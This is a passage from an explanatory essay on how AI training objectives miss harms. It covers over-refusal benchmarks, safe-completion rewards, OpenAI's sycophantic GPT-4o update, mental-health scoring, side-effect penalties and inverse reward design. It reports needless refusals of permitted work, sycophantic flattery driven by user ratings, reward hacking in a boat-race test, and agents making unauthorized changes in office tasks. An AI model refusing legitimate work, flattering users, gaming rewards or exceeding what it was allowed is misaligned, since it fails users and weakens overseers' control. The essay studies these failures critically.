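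Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The highest and lowest sacrificed one aim to the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable weight.

The limit applies to the average because the researchers found it hard to guarantee that every answer would be safe. With a limit of zero, nine answers with a cost of −1 can offset one with a cost of 9. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods meant to address this problem. One replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee, and the other constrains the whole distribution of costs.

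Three rounds of training cut the share of harmful answers given by Alpaca-7B, a small open model, from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human judges found the answers more helpful. The test included requests written for the same 14 categories, so this is good evidence that the method reduces the harms it measures, but no evidence about other harms. The method covered only single exchanges. Even within the categories, pairs of annotators agreed about safety only 66.5% of the time.

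### Why refusing is the easiest way to be safe

A model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer. Suppose the training score subtracts one point for a harmful answer and nothing for a refusal. If a request has a probability *p* of being dangerous, answering loses *p* points on average and refusing loses none, so the best strategy is to refuse whenever there is any doubt. If a needless refusal loses *r* points, the model should refuse only when:

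*p* > *r* ÷ (1 + *r*)

The model should refuse when the chance of danger is above 10% if *r* is one-ninth of a point, or above 50% if *r* is a full point.

The helpfulness reward in Safe RLHF discourages refusals somewhat, but average helpfulness doesn't show how often a model refuses harmless requests. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) write in *RefusalBench* that the first test dedicated to this problem was XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones. A later test, OR-Bench, has 80,000 prompts. In one OR-Bench example, a user wanted help with a website for debatable content and free speech, and Llama-3-8B refused.

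*Safety for Whom?* (2026) shows that a safety score can be misleading unless refusals of harmless prompts are also measured. Training the model Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests cut its unsafe answers on a broader set of harms from 26.3% to 0.1%, but it also raised the share of harmless XSTest prompts the model refused from 2% to 74%.

Studies disagree about whether safer models generally refuse more harmless requests. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.84 between models' safety scores and their rates of needless refusal. The Qwen 3.5 models, for example, score 98% to 99% on safety but answer only 78% to 84% of harmless borderline questions. But Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found almost no correlation between needless refusals and harmful answers across 21 downloadable models, many of them older. Four of their models show why:

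| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

The two studies used different models and prompts, and both results are plausible. Extra training on refusals can push a given model towards refusing everything, as it did with Qwen3-8B. But models also differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and a model that does this well can have low rates of both harmful answers and needless refusals.

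Needless refusals also affect some groups more than others. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. A related model refused to answer a user who had written about being proud to be Jewish. A rule against hate speech can therefore exclude the people it should protect, and an average refusal rate does not show the difference between groups.

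A refusal can stop a scientist's project. Weidener and colleagues gave 19 recent models 47 biology tasks, mostly in protein design. Each task had three versions, with the protein coming from a harmless human source, a risky organism or a highly dangerous one. The models' overall refusal rates ranged from less than 1% to about 95%.

The researchers also subtracted each model's refusal rate on the harmless versions from its rate on the most dangerous ones. A model that refuses nearly everything scores close to zero. Grok 4.20 had the widest gap, 79 percentage points, although it ranked seventh for refusals overall. A wide gap does not prove that the refusals were right, because even the most dangerous versions described legitimate research. Some refusals, including many from Anthropic's models, seem to come from filters around the model and not from its training.

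### Scoring the answer instead of the request

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its training to reduce both errors. Earlier models learned to sort requests into those to answer and those to refuse, so their responses depended on the wording. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a question about igniting a pyrotechnic material when it read like an engineering exercise, but refused a slightly more suspicious request for the same information.

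The new method scores what the model writes:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The safety score falls with the severity of a violation, and an answer can gain some helpfulness by explaining a refusal or suggesting an alternative. Suppose a full answer has a helpfulness of 0.9 but contains dangerous details that lower its safety to 0.3. Its combined score is 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27. A general explanation with a helpfulness of 0.6 and no dangerous details scores 0.6, and a bare refusal with a helpfulness of 0.1 scores 0.1. The general explanation scores highest, but a choice between only complying and refusing would have excluded it.

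Because the scores are multiplied, a response with a safety score of zero gets a reward of zero, however helpful it is. But if the company's policies don't cover a harm, the safety score stays at 1 and the reward depends on helpfulness alone.

OpenAI used this method for GPT-5. To isolate its effect, the company also trained two smaller models that differed only in their safety training, one with the new method and one on refusals. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policies rated 90% of the first model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the second's. They found the first model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The remaining unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful. On requests related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The comparison with o3 is weaker evidence of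 the method's effect, because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways.

### When users' approval became a reward

Training can also reward a harm by mistake. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

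OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weights can cause such a shift. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, and a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval makes up 30% of the total, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.71 to 0.62, but at 50% the flattering one does, 0.70 to 0.65. OpenAI did not give its actual weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the buttons contributed.

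Before its release, the model did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI also had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

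The safety tests that could block a release concentrated on malicious users. A sycophantic answer harms the user who receives it, and that user may well press thumbs-up, so more user ratings would not have revealed the problem.

OpenAI followed the ratings despite its testers' unease. Oregon's health commissioners, facing a similar conflict, had thrown out a list that looked wrong to them. Within two days of finishing the release, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first public statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

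The company then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also promised to treat problems with deception or personality as reasons to stop a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and user ratings are good. This last change matters most for harms without a metric, because it lets a tester's judgment stop a launch before anyone has developed a score.

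### Psychological harm gets a score

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many users showed signs of psychological trouble. In a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These groups overlap. For every 100 million weekly users, 0.07% is 70,000 people and 0.15% is 150,000.

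False alarms can greatly inflate such small percentages, as they can with the symptom checklists used in war zones. If one user in 10,000 showed real signs of psychosis or mania and a detector wrongly flagged six others, the estimate would also be 0.07%. OpenAI acknowledges that finding most of the real cases means accepting some false alarms, and that small changes in method can change the estimates substantially.

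With help from more than 170 clinicians, OpenAI wrote guides to good and bad replies and trained ChatGPT's default model to follow them. It also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard tests for future models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the share of replies that broke none of the company's policies before and after the update:

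| Test | August 2025 model | October 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Threatening harassment | 65.3% | 70.6% |

The two new areas had the lowest scores of all 13 categories in August, but by October emotional reliance had the highest. This is some of the clearest evidence that models handle a harm better once a developer scores it. The size of the gain is uncertain because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the first scores were bound to be low, and because another AI model graded the replies.

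On the tests, bad replies fell by about 90% for mental health and 95% for emotional reliance. Other measures show smaller improvements. OpenAI estimates that bad replies in real conversations fell by 65% and 80%, and clinicians who compared the October model with the older GPT-4o found 39% and 42% fewer undesired replies. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so even a perfect score would depend partly on whose judgment the grader copied.

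The new categories also have limits. OpenAI began with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms. It left out depression, arguing that its work on suicide and self-harm already covered the most acute form. The tests therefore had no category for someone who was seriously depressed but not suicidal.

### Testing with simulated users

By May 2026, some of the earlier tests had become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a replacement in which a simulated user holds a long conversation with the model and responds to what it writes. The grader checks every reply instead of only the last one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives results from August for the share of replies that broke no policy:

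| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June update) | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% |

Only the fall in the self-harm score was statistically significant. In trials with real users, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies in any of the three areas, and said it would investigate why the results differed. One possible reason is that the tests are much harsher than ordinary use. In its report on an earlier model, GPT-5.1, OpenAI says its offline tests are close to a worst case and typically begin with bad replies from past models. Trials with real users can measure how common a problem is, but a short trial could easily miss a rare failure.

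Scores can also change because the test changes. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 91.3% on self-harm in the May report and 83.9% in the August one. OpenAI warns against comparing results across reports, since its policies, graders and test conversations change.

An average over replies also leaves out how the failures are distributed. A score of 96% could mean that every conversation contains a few bad replies, or that 4% of conversations are bad throughout. A user with delusions would probably be much worse off after a conversation that is bad throughout than after a single bad reply. DALY totals likewise leave out how harm is distributed among people.

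The August report also introduced separate tests for users under 18. One covers eating disorders, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80.8%.

### Measuring what happens to users

These scores all measure the model's replies, not their effect on users. Suppose a man talks to a chatbot for four hours every night, and it regularly encourages him to see his friends. Every reply could pass the emotional-reliance test even if he never sees them again. The main metric records only whether a reply breaks a policy, so a curt referral to a helpline, which is a milder form of needless refusal, might pass even if a warmer reply would have helped more.

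*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomized trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed chatbot users over time and measured their loneliness, time spent socializing with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. These outcomes are much closer to what matters than a count of bad replies.

The researchers began the trial thinking that chatbots might help or harm users. Some earlier studies had found that short-term use can reduce loneliness, while others had linked emotional dependence on the companion chatbot Replika to worse mental health. The researchers concluded that heavy use alone cannot explain how people fare, because the user and the chatbot affect each other's behaviour. A grader that reads only the chatbot's reply has little information about the user's behaviour.

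Random assignment helps separate a chatbot's effects from the circumstances of the people who choose to use it. It helps less with habits that people choose themselves, such as how long they chat. If the people who chat longest are also the loneliest, chatting may have caused their loneliness or resulted from it.

OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* presented this research in March 2025, a month before the sycophantic update. The company therefore already had a way to measure users' emotional dependence when it released a model without testing for that dependence. Loneliness is hard to use as a training signal partly because training requires a score for each of a huge number of replies, while loneliness changes over weeks and depends on much besides the chatbot. Grading each reply is practical, but the grades are only a proxy for these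 slower changes.

Researchers could check the proxy by randomly assigning people to models with high or low emotional-reliance scores and measuring their dependence some weeks later. OpenAI's October 2025 reports include no such comparison. Without one, the rise from 50.7% to 97.6% is evidence that ChatGPT's replies follow the company's policy more often, but only indirect evidence that its users are less dependent.

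Clinics can look for harm by counting patients. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports on a study at one large medical centre, where 61% of the patients with "AI psychosis" were having their first episode of psychosis. This suggests that people without a known history of psychosis may be especially vulnerable, so a safeguard limited to users with a diagnosis would miss many of them. But patient records cannot show how many would have become ill without a chatbot, which has to be estimated, as indirect deaths in war are.

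## Ways to protect harms that are not measured

The theorems on omitted attributes show that an optimizer can increase any harm its objective leaves out. Adding the harm to the objective works only if somebody has already named it and learned to measure it, so researchers have looked for protections that require less foresight from the people who write objectives.

### Penalizing change

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive two remedies from their model. One requires the system to keep every attribute outside the proxy at its starting level. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility, because the other attributes have not changed.

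In the recommender example, revenue and engagement start at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6.78 each, which uses the whole budget. Holding diversity and well-being at those levels leaves no budget to raise revenue and engagement, so the total stays at 17.6. This avoids the fall to 14.1 but gives up the possible rise to 20. If all four attributes had started at 3, revenue and engagement could grow to 6.4 each while diversity and well-being stayed at 3, and the total would rise from 12 to 18.8.

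The remedy assumes the system can detect changes in attributes nobody has listed. In practice, researchers have tried penalizing change to the state of the world as a whole. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested this in SafeLife, a grid game in which patterns of cells live, die and spread. The agent earned points for tasks such as removing red cells. The researchers separately measured the damage it did to green cells, which did not affect its points.

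The simplest penalty grew with the difference between the current grid and the original one. In worlds where only the agent caused changes, it protected the green cells well, but the agent scored fewer points. In a world where new cells kept appearing on their own, the agent wandered and usually scored no points. This kind of penalty also counts changes that the agent did not cause.

A more refined penalty compares each action with doing nothing:

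adjusted reward = reward − λ × |value of the action − value of doing nothing|

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the two values measure how well the agent could still pursue an unrelated, automatically generated goal. The penalty is meant to limit damage because breaking things tends to reduce what anyone can do later. In the changing world, this agent did 39% as much damage as an agent with no penalty and earned 11% more reward. On one of the still tasks, it prevented only a quarter of the damage. When the researchers made λ large enough, the agent stopped moving. The method also seems poorly suited to harms that leave future options open, such as a night of terror during an airstrike.

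Another approach penalizes an AI system for departing from a trusted way of behaving. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start with a "base policy", such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true goal are correlated. They penalize the system for reaching situations that the base policy rarely reaches, and prove that this guarantees a minimum improvement in the true goal. In tests on traffic control, pandemic response, blood glucose and chatbot training, this penalty gave better results than the usual one, which compares only actions.

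According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), the penalty's strength is the spread of the proxy's values multiplied by √(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation between the proxy and the true goal. The strength is 0.44 times the spread when *r* is 0.9, and 0.87 times when *r* is 0.5. Someone has to estimate *r* without having written down the true goal, perhaps by asking people to judge a sample of outcomes. The method also preserves any harm the base policy already does. A planner that stayed close to a health ministry's past decisions would keep neglecting stillbirths if the ministry had always neglected them.

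Tests of AI agents that do office work can use a list of permitted changes instead of a list of harms. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and checked every change against what the user had authorized, so the test could catch mistakes that nobody had predicted. Of the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% also included an unauthorized change, such as commenting on an internal ticket after a request to answer a customer.

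This works because the software records every change and the tasks are small enough that someone can write down what is allowed. The test does not measure how much harm a change does, and it cannot detect harm from authorized actions. In a smaller study of 115 tasks, instructing three models to ask for confirmation cut unauthorized changes by 52% to 71%, but the share of tasks they completed fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

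### Revising the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy lets people inspect the world at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off. This does not help against a system that may destroy any amount of diversity for a trivial gain in revenue, and the safest choice then is to switch it off immediately. The researchers therefore assume that the system reduces an omitted attribute only when doing so helps it increase a measured one.

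Under that assumption, people should build each proxy from the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. In the recommender example, those are initially revenue and engagement. Once all four attributes reach 5, no trade improves the total, and people should stop the system. If they don't check again until diversity and well-being have fallen to 2, the total will already be back at its starting level. The guarantee therefore holds only if people check often enough for the speed at which the system changes the world, and the system does not interfere with their ability to revise its objective.

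Combining the two remedies works even better. At each step, people choose the attributes with the highest and lowest value per unit of resources, and the system trades one against the other while holding the rest constant. Trading diversity for revenue brings both to 5, and trading well-being for engagement brings those two to 5 as well, so the total reaches its maximum of 20 in two steps.

Under this scheme, people never have to write a complete objective, but at each check they must be able to judge every attribute that matters. Revising the objective will protect something as hard to measure as community well-being only if someone can tell when it is getting worse. The checks will also miss harms that take longer to appear than the time between checks.

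AI developers already revise their proxies by collecting new human comparisons of a model's latest answers and retraining the reward model on them. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of this on a small language model. The gap between the learned reward and the true one tended to shrink with each round, particularly when the researchers kept the comparisons from earlier rounds. For most versions of the method, the gains faded after three rounds, and a small gap remained after four. Models that started each round from the previous round's version often failed to recover from early mistakes.

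In this experiment, a larger reward model replaced the human judges, and its scores also defined the true reward, so its judgments covered everything that the true reward included. If human judges overlook a harm, as ChatGPT's users did when they approved of flattering answers, more rounds of their comparisons will not add that harm to the reward.

### Treating the objective as evidence

A system could also treat its stated objective as a clue to what its designers wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) assumes that designers choose an objective because it leads to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. The system therefore gives more probability to possible true objectives under which the stated one would have worked well in those situations. It then avoids actions that would be very bad under any plausible true objective.

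Suppose a designer tells a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass, and tests it where there is no lava. The designer's instructions are consistent with any value for lava. The robot later has to choose between a four-step path across one square of lava and an eight-step path around it, and it loses 1 point per step. If crossing lava might be worth +10 or −10, the short path scores 6 or −14, while the long path scores −8 either way. The robot compares the worst cases and takes the long path. If it averaged the two possible scores instead, the short path would score −4 and the robot would drive into the lava.

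Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in 2017 on simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. A robot that followed its objective literally often crossed the lava, while one that used inverse reward design reliably avoided it when its sensors could identify the terrain. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and received 50 numbers describing each square. It still avoided lava when its objective used those numbers directly. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the labels made it harder to work out what the objective rewarded and how uncertain that was.

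The same caution would make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The method also needs a set of candidate objectives that includes something close to the true one. The researchers thought the robot would eventually have to ask its designer questions.

The method protects only against unforeseen harms, which is its most serious limit for omitted harms. If a harm was already present in the designers' test situations and they gave it no weight, the method counts the omission as evidence that they did not mind the harm. Stillbirths were common throughout the decades in which analysts calculated DALYs, so a system that interpreted the DALY this way would treat stillbirths as unimportant.

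Later researchers have changed what the system is uncertain about. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) still assumes that the designer implicitly knows the true objective. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) assumes that designers are unsure how to express their preferences until they have had time to work them out. The second assumption better describes someone weighing blindness against neck pain for the first time.

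Other recent methods skip the inference and simply distrust uncertain scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) has a language model write several answers and chooses among them by:

cautious score = estimated reward − λ × uncertainty

If λ is 1, an answer with an estimated reward of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.5 scores 0.4, while a more familiar answer with a reward of 0.7 and an uncertainty of 0.1 scores 0.6. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise treats uncertainty as a sign that the objective may be wrong. Neither method would help much with a harm that the scoring model has consistently learned to ignore, because the model's estimate would be wrong but its uncertainty would be low.

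Language models might infer unstated goals from their general knowledge, but the evidence is mixed. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested models on a boat race that rewards them for stepping on arrows, although the hidden goal is to complete laps. GPT-5-mini stepped on and off the same arrow, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps without being told to and scored 48.4 on the hidden goal. A related model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, scored −9.1 without instructions and only 22.0 when told to complete laps. Training smaller models on the visible reward widened the gap between their visible and hidden scores. The best current models are well ahead of the ones tested and may infer more.

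### Floors instead of weights

A floor is a minimum that the optimizer may not go below, however much it could gain by doing so. For a harm, the limit is a maximum. With either limit, the optimizer does not need a rate for trading the protected attribute against everything else.

If the recommender system must keep diversity and well-being at 4 or above, it will raise revenue and engagement to 5.83 each, for a total of 19.7. The floor does not have to be precise, because any value between 2 and 6.78 leaves the total higher than it was at the start.

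*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies this idea to language models as they write an answer. The method maximizes one reward, such as helpfulness, and requires the others to meet thresholds. It draws on Herbert Simon's theory that people often look for options that are good enough on most counts instead of the best on all of them. The US military's no-strike list similarly protects hospitals without an estimate of how losing one would affect patients.

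Floors also have drawbacks. The optimizer will lower diversity to exactly 4, because diversity above the floor does not raise its score. Several floors may also be impossible to meet together. Keeping all four attributes at 6 would require 144 units, but the budget is 100. And a strict floor forbids even a tiny breach that would prevent a much larger harm elsewhere.

A softer alternative is to penalize agents for breaking specific rules. *RLVP* (2026) trained agents with one reward for completing a task and a separate penalty for breaking rules on the way, such as changing a file without reading it first. On a difficult set of computer tasks, the penalty cut harmful actions to about a sixth. The model almost never completed those tasks with or without the penalty, so the result is little evidence of how the penalty affects useful work. On simpler tasks, the agents usually succeeded and almost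 never broke a rule.

Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only move the difficulty from writing a reward to writing the constraints. They are right about omitted harms, since nobody sets a floor for a harm they have not thought of. But a floor is easier to write than a weight when people agree on what would be intolerable and disagree about everything above that level.

### Publishing several answers

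When people disagree about weights, an analyst can calculate the result under several sets of weights. Suppose a council is considering two replacements for its current health programme. In the table, the first weight in each pair is for an illness and the second is for a case of lasting distress.

| Programme | Illnesses prevented | Cases of distress prevented | Score at 0.8 and 0.2 | Score at 0.5 and 0.5 | Score at 0.3 and 0.7 |
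|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Clean water | 200 | 90 | 178 | 145 | 123 |
| Counselling | 40 | 220 | 76 | 130 | 166 |

Clean water beats the current programme under all three sets of weights, so the council can switch to it without agreeing on the weights. Counselling beats the current programme under only two. To choose between clean water and counselling, the council needs to debate whether distress should get more than about 55% of the weight.

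The analyst's choice of sets still matters. Clean water would lose to the current programme if distress had more than 91% of the weight, but no set in the table gives it that much. A harm with no column has a weight of zero in every set, so agreement among the sets can be falsely reassuring.

AI developers face a further problem because each training run needs a definite objective. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) scores language models under any set of weights that adds up to 1, and proposes keeping a small portfolio of models instead of a single compromise. A portfolio handles differences in taste between users better than harms to third parties, because the user choosing a model is not the one who would be harmed.

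Analysts can also report each harm separately and leave out the total. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, DeepSeek V3.2 achieved the user's goal in 87.6% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 88.1%, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorized changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. A buyer who saw only the success rates would have had no reason to prefer either model.

Reporting a harm in a separate column keeps it from being ignored only if the column affects the decision, and the Global Burden of Disease study's separate figure for stillbirths may not affect decisions. More columns also take time to fill in and give developers more numbers to game. For example, an agent could avoid all unauthorized changes by answering every request with a question, so a benchmark that tracks unauthorized changes also has to track unnecessary questions. Yu and colleagues warn more generally that fixed safety metrics encourage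 this kind of gaming.

### Giving people the power to object

People can notice some harms before anyone can measure them. OpenAI released a sycophantic model despite its testers' unease, then promised to let qualitative evidence block a launch. The promise addresses the right failure, but it does not yet show that such a rule works.

The main drawback of letting testers halt a release is false alarms. Suppose five of every 100 planned releases have a serious hidden problem, and testers notice three of them but also object to ten harmless releases. Only three of the 13 halts would be justified. This is a good reason for a halt to start an investigation with a deadline instead of cancelling the release. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the testers' judgment affected anything unless there is a written reason for each halt and each decision to overrule one.

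Testers may not recognize harms that fall on people unlike themselves. Yu and colleagues recommend involving outsiders in the design of safety benchmarks, and propose a public portal where people could report new failures and get credit. They do not report testing either idea.

Oregon's health plan tested public participation through consumer commissioners and a telephone survey, with mixed results. Officials had already written the survey's list of symptoms, so residents had more influence over how symptoms were weighted than over which ones were listed, and most residents were rating conditions they did not have. A better trial would ask people with a condition what the list had missed before asking anyone to rate the items on it.

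Participation lets more people name harms, though someone must still name them. It works less well when victims cannot take part, as with infants, or do not know what caused their loss. For example, an applicant whom a hiring system wrongly rejects may never learn that software made the decision.

### Williams's case for explicit numbers

The health economist Alan Williams thought that people who care about a neglected value should put a number on it. In a 1997 passage that Schroeder quotes, he dismissed unquantified ethical principles as "vaguely appealing but ambiguous" slogans. He argued that an institution needs numbers to apply a rule consistently and to let others check whether it has done so.

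Others want health measures to contain as few value judgements as possible. They argue that economists have no special expertise in ethics, that decision-makers should make these judgements, and that a total with value judgements built into it may confuse the people who use it. These are good reasons for economists not to choose the weights alone, but weaker reasons for leaving the weights unstated, because a decision-maker choosing between programmes will trade one harm against another anyway.

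Oregon's experience supports Williams, because critics had more to dispute in the survey's weights than in the commissioners' later judgments. But an explicit weight can still be badly wrong, and it doesn't account for a harm that has no category, so his argument is strongest for harms that people have already named and can count.

The council in the example weighs distress against illness even if it doesn't publish a weight. If it chooses clean water over counselling on these figures, it has given distress less than about 55% of the total weight. If it published a weight of 40%, residents who think that is too low could object before the council spends the money.
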